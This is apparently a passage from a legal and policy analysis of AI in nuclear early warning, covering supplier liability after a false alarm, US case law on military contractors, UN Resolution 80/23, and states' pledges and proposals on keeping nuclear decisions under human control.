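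A state and its AI supplier can divide losses by contract, either by capping what the supplier owes or by making one of them insure the other. These terms do not bind anyone outside the contract, so victims of a mistaken strike keep whatever claims the law gives them. The state also remains responsible under international law, even if the supplier has promised to cover all losses.

### Whether a supplier should set limits

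Before signing a contract, a company should be free to refuse to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe, just as the government is free to buy elsewhere. Google made a similar choice in 2018, when it decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage.

A right to approve individual operations would be much harder to defend. If an officer had to phone a supplier during an attack, an unelected executive would share a decision that belongs to the president, and the call would take minutes the president needs. Anthropic denies that it wanted such a right, and a contract could explicitly rule it out.

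Restrictions that a supplier trains into a model are a harder case. Suppose the supplier of a warning model trained it never to describe an attack as confirmed until a second sensor had detected it. That would be a sensible safeguard, but on the appeals court's reading, the Pentagon might be able to treat it as manipulation if the supplier had added it without the Pentagon's agreement. The danger to an operation comes from restrictions the military doesn't know about. A supplier should therefore disclose every restriction it has deliberately trained into the model, and the military should test each one and accept or reject it before the model enters service.

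Limits set by suppliers are a poor substitute for legislation, because a statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A company can also relax its terms when its management changes or it needs the revenue.

### Why the Flight 655 families could not sue the manufacturers

Relatives of some of the passengers on Flight 655 sued the United States and several companies that helped build Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes. They accused the government of negligence and the companies of supplying a defective system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court in California ruled that judges could hear such a case but dismissed all the claims.

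The claim against the government failed because the statute that lets people sue it for negligence excludes the armed forces' combatant activities "during time of war". The judges held that this did not require a declared war, and that the American operations in the Gulf qualified. They also held that the exclusion applied even if the crew had been careless.

The exception's wording does not protect companies, but the judges extended its effect to them. They reasoned that, in combat, the law imposes no duty of care towards people against whom the military directs force, and that letting families sue the manufacturer under state product liability law would create a duty that Congress had meant to exclude. The court therefore never examined whether Aegis was defective. Since the system's data were correct, the families' best argument would probably have been about the design of its displays.

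The protection may now be narrower. In *Hencely v. Fluor* (2026), the Supreme Court allowed a soldier wounded by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan to sue a contractor, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. The makers of Aegis had a stronger claim to protection than that contractor, because the military itself decided to fire. A supplier that had secretly departed from its contract would have a weaker claim than either.

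### The government contractor defence

The Supreme Court had already given contractors a separate defence six days before the Vincennes fired. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Court held by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions are met:

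- the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the United States did not.

The majority reasoned that a military design reflects the government's trade-offs between safety and performance, and that contractors would pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that Congress had considered giving contractors this protection but had not done so.

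Machine learning fits the first condition badly. An officer can approve an engineer's drawing of a hatch, but nobody writes the internal rules of a learned model. Approving a maximum error rate would probably not be enough, because the supplier could still choose the training data and almost everything else. Suppliers of existing commercial products also have difficulty meeting this condition. In 2020 a federal judge denied 3M the defence for earplugs it had sold to the military, because the government had not approved reasonably precise specifications for their design.

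Conformity is also hard to judge from one failure. Suppose the specification allows one false alarm every ten years, at random. A model that met it exactly would have a chance of

1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 10%

of giving at least one false alarm in its first year. An early false alarm would be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove that the model failed the specification.

The third condition encourages suppliers to disclose known weaknesses, because a supplier that conceals one loses the defence. But it covers only dangers the supplier actually knew about, so a company that never tested its model on sunlit clouds might keep the defence, while a more careful company that found the problem and stayed silent would lose it. The military can correct this by requiring the tests in the contract.

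### Indemnity for unusually hazardous work

A supplier can also ask the government to cover its losses. The government cannot normally promise to pay an unlimited sum in the future, because Congress has to appropriate the money first. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, allows an exception for defence contracts that involve "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks. A senior official must approve the indemnity, the contract must define the risk, and the government pays only for losses that insurance does not cover.

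The standard clause excludes losses caused by wilful misconduct or bad faith by the company's senior managers, but not those caused by ordinary carelessness. Indemnifying carelessness makes sense for work that no insurer would cover, but it weakens the company's financial incentive to test thoroughly. The government could make the indemnity conditional on specified tests and on full disclosure of known faults.

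### The supplier in the test scenario

If the state in the test scenario were the United States, foreign survivors could not recover from the government in an American court, because the statute excludes claims that arise in a foreign country as well as those covered by the combat exception. The supplier could invoke *Koohi* against their claims. The survivors could argue that *Koohi* does not apply because the Vincennes was already exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats, whereas no war was under way when the president acted on the false alarm. A court might well answer that a nuclear strike itself creates a time of war, though no court has had to decide the question.

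If *Koohi* did not apply, the supplier would have to rely on *Boyle*, and its defense would depend on how closely the government had supervised the design and what the supplier had disclosed. An American court could therefore leave the victims with no one to sue, even if the defect was clear. They might do better in their own country, whose courts need not follow either case and could seize the supplier's assets there. The indemnity would then matter, because a company could hardly pay for the destruction of a town by itself.

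The government might also bring a claim against its supplier. Under standard federal clauses, once the government has accepted a product, it can usually claim only for hidden defects, fraud or gross mistakes amounting to fraud. An error that a model learned in training and that no test caught may well count as a hidden defect. But contracts for expensive equipment often limit the supplier's liability for later damage to government property, so a supplier that acted honestly might owe little more than a replacement model.

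### Tracing the error

Before a court could apply any of these rules, investigators would have to find out what went wrong. This technical inquiry is separate from deciding whether the launch is legally attributable to the state. The same false warning could result from a mistake by the company that trained the model, the integrator that connected it to the sensors, the command that chose how to use it, or the officer at the screen.

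| Fault | Example | Logs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in the model | It classifies sunlit cloud as missiles, in conditions the supplier said it could handle | The exact model version, settings and inputs, with the training and test records |
| Faulty integration | Connecting software sends exercise data to the live model | Raw sensor recordings, the data the model received, and a history of changes to the connecting software |
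| Unsuitable use | The command uses a tool approved only for alerting officers as proof of an attack | The supplier's written limits, proof that the command received them, and the command's own approvals |
| Operator's error | The screen marks the warning as unconfirmed, but the officer reports it as confirmed | Recordings of the screen, the controls and the officer's calls |

Investigators would start by comparing the raw sensor recordings with the data the model received. If these differ in a way that would explain the warning, the fault probably lies in the integration. In the false alarm of November 1979, for example, test data reached a live display. If they match, investigators can run the same inputs through an identical copy of the model. The California court found that deployed versions of Claude are static and cannot change on their own, which would make such a test possible. Some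 models give different answers to the same input, so the log should also include any random values the software used.

Reproducing the false warning would show that the model made the error, but an error is not always a legal defect. In many American states, a person claiming a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Engineers could retrain the model with more images of sunlit cloud and check whether it still detected real launches. If the retrained model missed some launches, the supplier could argue that the original design was a reasonable compromise.

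The government would hold most of these records, and it might refuse to release them. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies argued that they had failed to deliver a stealth aircraft because the Navy withheld what it knew about the technology. The Supreme Court found that state secrets made this claim impossible to try, and left both sides where they had been before the lawsuit. A contract could reduce the problem by requiring that a sealed copy of the model and its logs be kept outside the command, where investigators with security clearance could examine it.

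The investigation might well find several causes. The officers in the test scenario saw only one combined report. The supplier may have designed the display that way, the integrator may have removed the separate reports to simplify the screen, or the command may have asked for a single answer. The specifications and the messages about them would show which of these happened. If the command had insisted on the single display after the supplier warned it of the danger, the supplier would have a strong defence under *Boyle*.

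## The United Nations resolution of 2025 and governments' promises of human control

American statutes and contracts bind only the American government and its suppliers, but a false warning in one country can lead to a strike on another. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, though seven have separately said, in different words, that humans will stay in control.

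### What the Assembly asked for

Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over NC3 systems until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. The demand covers much more than the launch order. NC3 includes attack-warning equipment, so the demand would apply to a model that merges satellite and radar data. But the drafters defined neither control nor oversight, so a government could claim to meet the demand if an officer watches a system and can switch it off.

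In the second paragraph, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that humans control any NC3 system that contains AI, and that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also urges them to put those policies into operation and to tell relevant forums how they have done so. They would do this voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so a government could disclose almost nothing and still say it had complied.

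The request's wording may also exclude India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. It uses the term "nuclear-weapon State", which the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 reserves for states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, namely the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The demand in the first paragraph does apply to the other four countries.

In the other two paragraphs, the Assembly called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on the provisional agenda for its next session, which opened in September 2026. The agenda listing did not oblige any government to propose a new text, and the Assembly does not appear to have adopted a successor resolution by early December.

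### Who opposed it, and why

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists six nuclear-armed states among the opponents: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The draft had already passed the First Committee, where member states vote on disarmament texts before they reach the full Assembly. The vote there was 115 to 8, again with 44 abstentions, according to Bjertén and Varella (2025) in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The same eight states opposed the resolution in the Assembly, joined by the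 Central African Republic.

France's *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025), delivered also for Britain and the United States, gave one reason for opposing the text: it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. In the next sentence, the three governments repeated their commitment to human control.

Their objection has some basis, because the only benefits the Assembly mentioned were for disarmament, such as better verification. It did not mention software that might catch a false alarm. But other governments had the same complaint and voted differently. Switzerland said the text could have better highlighted how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but voted in favour. Japan wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and abstained. Both statements are in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. The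 lack of a paragraph on benefits is therefore unlikely to fully explain the three votes against.

The resolution's sponsors may be part of the reason Britain, France and the United States opposed it. Mexico led the drafting, and the United Nations' catalogue entry for the draft (2025) lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as its original co-sponsors. All six belong to the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, a treaty that Britain, France and the United States reject. The United States had also turned against UN work on AI in general. It supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against the follow-up in 2025, saying it risked "creating a global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Britain and France did not oppose the follow-up, so they presumably objected to the text of the nuclear resolution.

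North Korea has a more specific reason to object. A law it adopted in September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command and control system. The wording may mean that officers would follow a plan approved in advance, and nobody has shown that a machine would launch the strike. Either way, the government would probably not welcome a demand for human control over every part of that system.

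Some supporters were dissatisfied too. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in an attempt to win over nuclear-armed states, which "still elected to turn their back". Zimbabwe (2025) described the text as a demand for "total and uncompromised human control", though its wording requires less. Switzerland made the criticism most useful to a lawyer, that the drafters had not considered what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular and had hardly described the follow-up work. It also abstained in a separate vote on a paragraph about technical faults, because the paragraph mixed general digital risks with those specific to AI and might overstate the danger.

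### The pledges word by word

In 2021 a commission Congress set up to advise on AI recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association has collected governments' statements on the subject, with Russia's in an unofficial machine translation.

| State | Wording | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Joint paper for the NPT conference, August 2022; repeated at the UN in October 2025 |
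| United States | A human in the loop, "in all cases", for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Report for the 2026 NPT conference |
| Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 |
| Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Report for the 2026 NPT conference |
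| China and the United States | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Meeting of Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 |
| China | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | White paper, November 2025 |
| India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 |
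| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Submission to the UN on military AI |

France's report for the 2026 conference referred to the joint commitment but added no new one. North Korea and Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, have made no comparable pledge.

The promises differ mainly in whether they cover only the decision to launch or also what informs it. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision, and India's probably does too. The state in the test scenario would have kept such a promise, since its president gave the order. Only Britain, France and the United States have clearly promised, in their own national policies, to maintain human control over the information as well. Pakistan came close by endorsing a summit document in Seoul in 2024 that used the same phrase about "informing and executing".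 The document was not legally binding, and China declined to endorse it.

The 2026 American report added "in all cases" to the promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, but dropped the Review's reference to actions "critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. This may matter because a government could argue that it has a human in the loop for "informing" the president if a person takes part at any point, even though the new version sounds firmer. In the test scenario, officers passed on the model's report, so the 2026 promise was arguably kept. Under the 2022 wording, one could argue that merging the satellite and radar data was a critical action and that no human controlled it.

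Russia's sentence describes a practice but does not commit Russia to continuing it, although Kimball quotes the same report as calling the approach "an immutable constant". Machines could also do a great deal while humans keep a "decisive role". An arrangement like Perimeter, with permission given in advance and an officer in a bunker, might well fit that description.

China adds in its white paper that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility". This wording assigns responsibility for a launch without requiring that anyone have a real chance to prevent it. Pakistan is the only one of the seven states to use the word "meaningful". It says other states have promised meaningful control, but the word does not appear in their pledges.

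According to Kimball, the State Department's original 2023 draft of a political declaration on military AI asked states to maintain human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The version now published does not include that request.

### Why the resolution does not bind

Resolution 80/23 is not legally binding, although it uses the word "demands". Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can bind members on a few internal matters, such as the budget, but it can only make recommendations on disarmament.

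A resolution can still be evidence of customary law, which arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that a series of Assembly resolutions declaring the use of such weapons illegal did not establish this belief, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. Resolution 80/23 has the same weakness. The Court also gives particular weight to the practice of the states most affected by a rule, and none of those states voted for Resolution 80/23.

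The pledges offer a better argument for a customary rule, at least a narrow one. Seven nuclear-armed states say that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons, and no state is known to have handed the decision to software. But the three Western governments called their 2022 commitment a "long-standing policy", and a policy that a state follows by choice, however consistently, does not create custom.

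### When a public promise becomes an obligation

A state can bind itself without a treaty. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The following year, the French president and several ministers stated publicly that the tests planned for that summer would be the last in the atmosphere. In the *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974, the Court held by nine votes to six that these statements legally bound France, so there was nothing left to decide. The Court required only that France had made the promise publicly and intended to be bound, not that anyone had accepted it or offered anything in return. It added, however, that statements limiting a state's freedom of action should be interpreted restrictively.

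The judges inferred France's intention from statements that mentioned no legal obligation. Judge Federico de Castro objected in dissent that France seemed to regard the matter as political. The Court was more cautious in 1986, in a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali. Mali's president had told an interviewer that his government would accept a commission's decision even if the frontier ran through Mali's capital. A chamber of the Court held that the statement did not bind Mali, because the two countries could have made a formal agreement if they had wanted one.

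The International Law Commission drew on these cases for ten guiding principles, which it adopted in 2006. The principles are not binding themselves, but they are the best available guide. A declaration creates obligations only if:

- the state makes it publicly and shows a will to be bound;
- the speaker has authority, which the principles recognise in heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers because of their office;
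- its terms are clear and specific.

A court also considers the circumstances of the promise and how other states reacted, and it interprets the promise narrowly when its scope is unclear. Once bound, a state may not revoke its promise arbitrarily.

All seven governments made their statements publicly. The statement by Biden and Xi has the strongest authority because both were heads of state. India's came from its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, who was the foreign ministry's senior civil servant, not the minister, so another country would have to show that he was authorised to bind the state.

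A bigger problem is that "human control" has no agreed meaning. France's promise in 1974, by contrast, was specific enough that any country with the right instruments could have detected a breach.

The pledges differ in how much they suggest an intention to be bound. Biden and Xi affirmed a *need* to maintain human control, which is weaker than undertaking to maintain it. The Assembly left out "the need" when it quoted them, which made the statement look more like a promise than it was. Biden and Xi also met face to face and could have signed an agreement, so the reasoning in the Mali case counts against treating their words as binding. Pakistan only supports a principle. Britain's strategy says "we will ensure" political control, and India's says decisions "will remain" under human control. Both are phrased as promises, though Britain's appears in a document about its own defence policy.

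The joint pledge by Britain, France and the United States is probably the best candidate for a legally binding promise. The three governments made the pledge at an international conference, repeated it to the whole UN membership and called it a "commitment". A lawyer for another state could argue that this is at least as formal as a French minister's press conference in 1974. Their own lawyers would answer that the governments repeated the pledge while voting against a resolution that demanded much the same thing, which suggests they wanted to keep it as policy. Other states' reactions give little support to either argument, because the Assembly only "took note" of the pledges and no state is known to have relied on them. A court would more likely than not find the commitment political rather than legally binding.

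Even a binding promise of human control could leave out most uses of AI if it were read narrowly. When France announced new underground nuclear tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen its earlier case against French testing. The Court refused because its 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests. A state that had bound itself to human control over "the decision to use" nuclear weapons could likewise argue that its promise did not cover AI in its satellites.

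The pledges may have a more modest use in the dispute over mistaken self-defence. A government that has publicly pledged that humans control every action critical to informing its leader would find it harder to argue that a machine warning no one had examined was a reasonable basis for war. This inference does not depend on the pledge being binding, since a public statement can be evidence of what a state knew it ought to do.

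### What the meetings of 2026 produced

The five-yearly conference to review the NPT ended in May without an agreed outcome, for the third time in a row. It works by consensus, so one government can block the final document. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association and campaigns for disarmament, blames the five nuclear-weapon states for removing any commitment to negotiate on disarmament. AI did not cause the failure. The conference's main contribution on AI was the national reports, in which the United States and Russia each described their policy on human control. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* reports that in October the First Committee voted 150 to 7, with 25 abstentions, for a resolution that noted the failure and called on the nuclear-weapon states to meet their obligations.

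Wider discussions of military AI also produced little. According to Kimball, the summit in A Coruña, Spain, which followed the one in Seoul, lacked American, Russian and Chinese support, and informal UN exchanges were inconclusive. In July the Arms Control Association could find no active talks between the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice.

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China confirmed the dialogue under a different name. The two governments could use it to add detail to their 2024 statement, but it is unclear whether either intends to discuss nuclear systems there.

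In November, states met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Around 100 countries wanted rules for weapons that operate with little or no human oversight, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Africanews. The conference agreed to discuss possible new rules for up to two more years, but no state committed to making them binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. That treaty would probably not have covered an AI model that only reports incoming missiles. But negotiators might have had to agree on what human control means, and their definition could have been used in the nuclear debate.

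The parties to the 2017 ban treaty held their first review conference in New York in the week that ended on 4 December. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that all 75 parties called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. Unlike Resolution 80/23, their declaration expressly mentions early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. A treaty cannot bind states outside it, so the parties could only appeal to them. The appeal was slightly awkward because it asked other governments to take better care of weapons that the parties want abolished.

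*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, an analysis by the Observer Research Foundation in India, attributed the 2025 resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The meetings since then mostly support that view.

### A binding rule

Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states commit, jointly or in a binding agreement, to keeping human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The simplest version would allow only a person to decide to launch.

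Other states could verify some of this. They could read each government's published doctrine and check whether its law assigned the decision to a person. With that government's cooperation, they might watch an exercise in which crews authenticate an order. They could not prove that no automatic mode existed, because engineers could hide one in millions of lines of code or install one after the inspectors left.

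Governments have accepted unverifiable nuclear promises before. In January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries, although neither side could check compliance and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The agreement still had some political value. A rule requiring humans to make launch decisions would have more, because it would replace seven differently worded policy pledges with one binding obligation.

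Nuclear-armed states might still refuse such a rule. North Korea may want an automatic response in case its leaders are attacked, and Russia may not want to explain its Perimeter system. The Trump administration objects in principle to international control of AI. Any government might also fear that rivals would cheat while it complied. These are reasons to expect little from verification, but they are weak reasons for a state to reject a ban on something it says it will never do.

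A rule that also covered the information reaching the leader would address the more likely danger, but it would be much harder to agree on. Negotiators would have to decide which software counts as AI and which actions are critical, and some governments would have to change systems they already use.

### Separating AI from launch authority

Kimball also wants AI that assists early warning to remain physically disconnected from launch authority. In principle, an inspector could confirm this by tracing the cables between two computers, which would be easier than confirming the absence of a hidden program. But no government is likely to let foreigners trace the cables in its command centres, because an enemy could use the same information to choose which ones to cut. States could exchange general diagrams instead, but a government could leave connections out of its diagram.

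Cost may be another obstacle. Kimball warns that the Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems, and more connections make it more expensive to keep one function separate. Some officers would also object that transferring a warning by hand takes time when they have only minutes.

In the test scenario, separating the two systems would help only if the officers between them could see the separate sensor reports. A foreign inspector would find it even harder to confirm this than to confirm a cable's route.

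### Reporting to other states

Nuclear-armed states could report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in command and control and what they do about the risks. Kimball presents this as an extension of the voluntary reporting in Resolution 80/23. The group would need to include all nine nuclear-armed states, since India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the NPT and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

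Without revealing any code, a useful report could state which functions use machine learning, whether the leader receives satellite and radar findings separately, and when the state last carried out a fail-safe review. Outsiders could confirm that the report existed, compare it with the previous year's, and check it against budgets, contracts and testimony to legislatures. These checks would work better for the United States than for China, Russia or North Korea, which publish far less, and American officials could reasonably complain about the imbalance.

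Reporting seems more achievable than inspection or a broad treaty, even though the reports would be hard to check. The strongest objection is secrecy, since an enemy could exploit any weakness a government reported. A state may also benefit from ambiguity if it wants its enemies to overestimate its technology. But the three items above would disclose little of military value, and several governments have already told the NPT conference something about the first principle behind them.

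### An incident hotline

Washington and Moscow have had a direct link since 1963. A 1971 agreement requires each to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, when either could create a risk of nuclear war. That obligation already covers a machine-learning model's report of unexplained missiles. India and Pakistan agreed in 2007 to notify each other of nuclear accidents. A new hotline would be most useful between the United States and China, or as a shared arrangement among all nine nuclear-armed states.

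Operators can easily verify that the link works by exchanging test messages every day, but they can't verify what the person at the other end tells them. If the president in the test scenario had called the leader of the supposed attacking country, that leader would have denied launching anything, but a leader who had launched would probably have said the same. The denial would have been more persuasive with evidence, such as data from the other country's own sensors.

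The United States and Russia once planned to share data of this kind. To prevent an accidental nuclear war, they agreed in 2000 to set up a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would exchange early-warning information on missile launches. The centre never opened, in part because the two governments could not agree on taxes and liability for damage.

Messages can also fail to reach the right people. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile. And a government may choose not to answer, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

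A state might refuse to join because reporting a malfunction reveals a weakness, or because an enemy could use false reports to delay a response. It might also worry that its words would be used against it in a later claim. Governments could remove that last concern by agreeing that nothing said on the hotline may serve as evidence of liability, much as many legal systems protect settlement offers. Investigators could not then use the call as an admission, but they could still use the sensor data and the logs.
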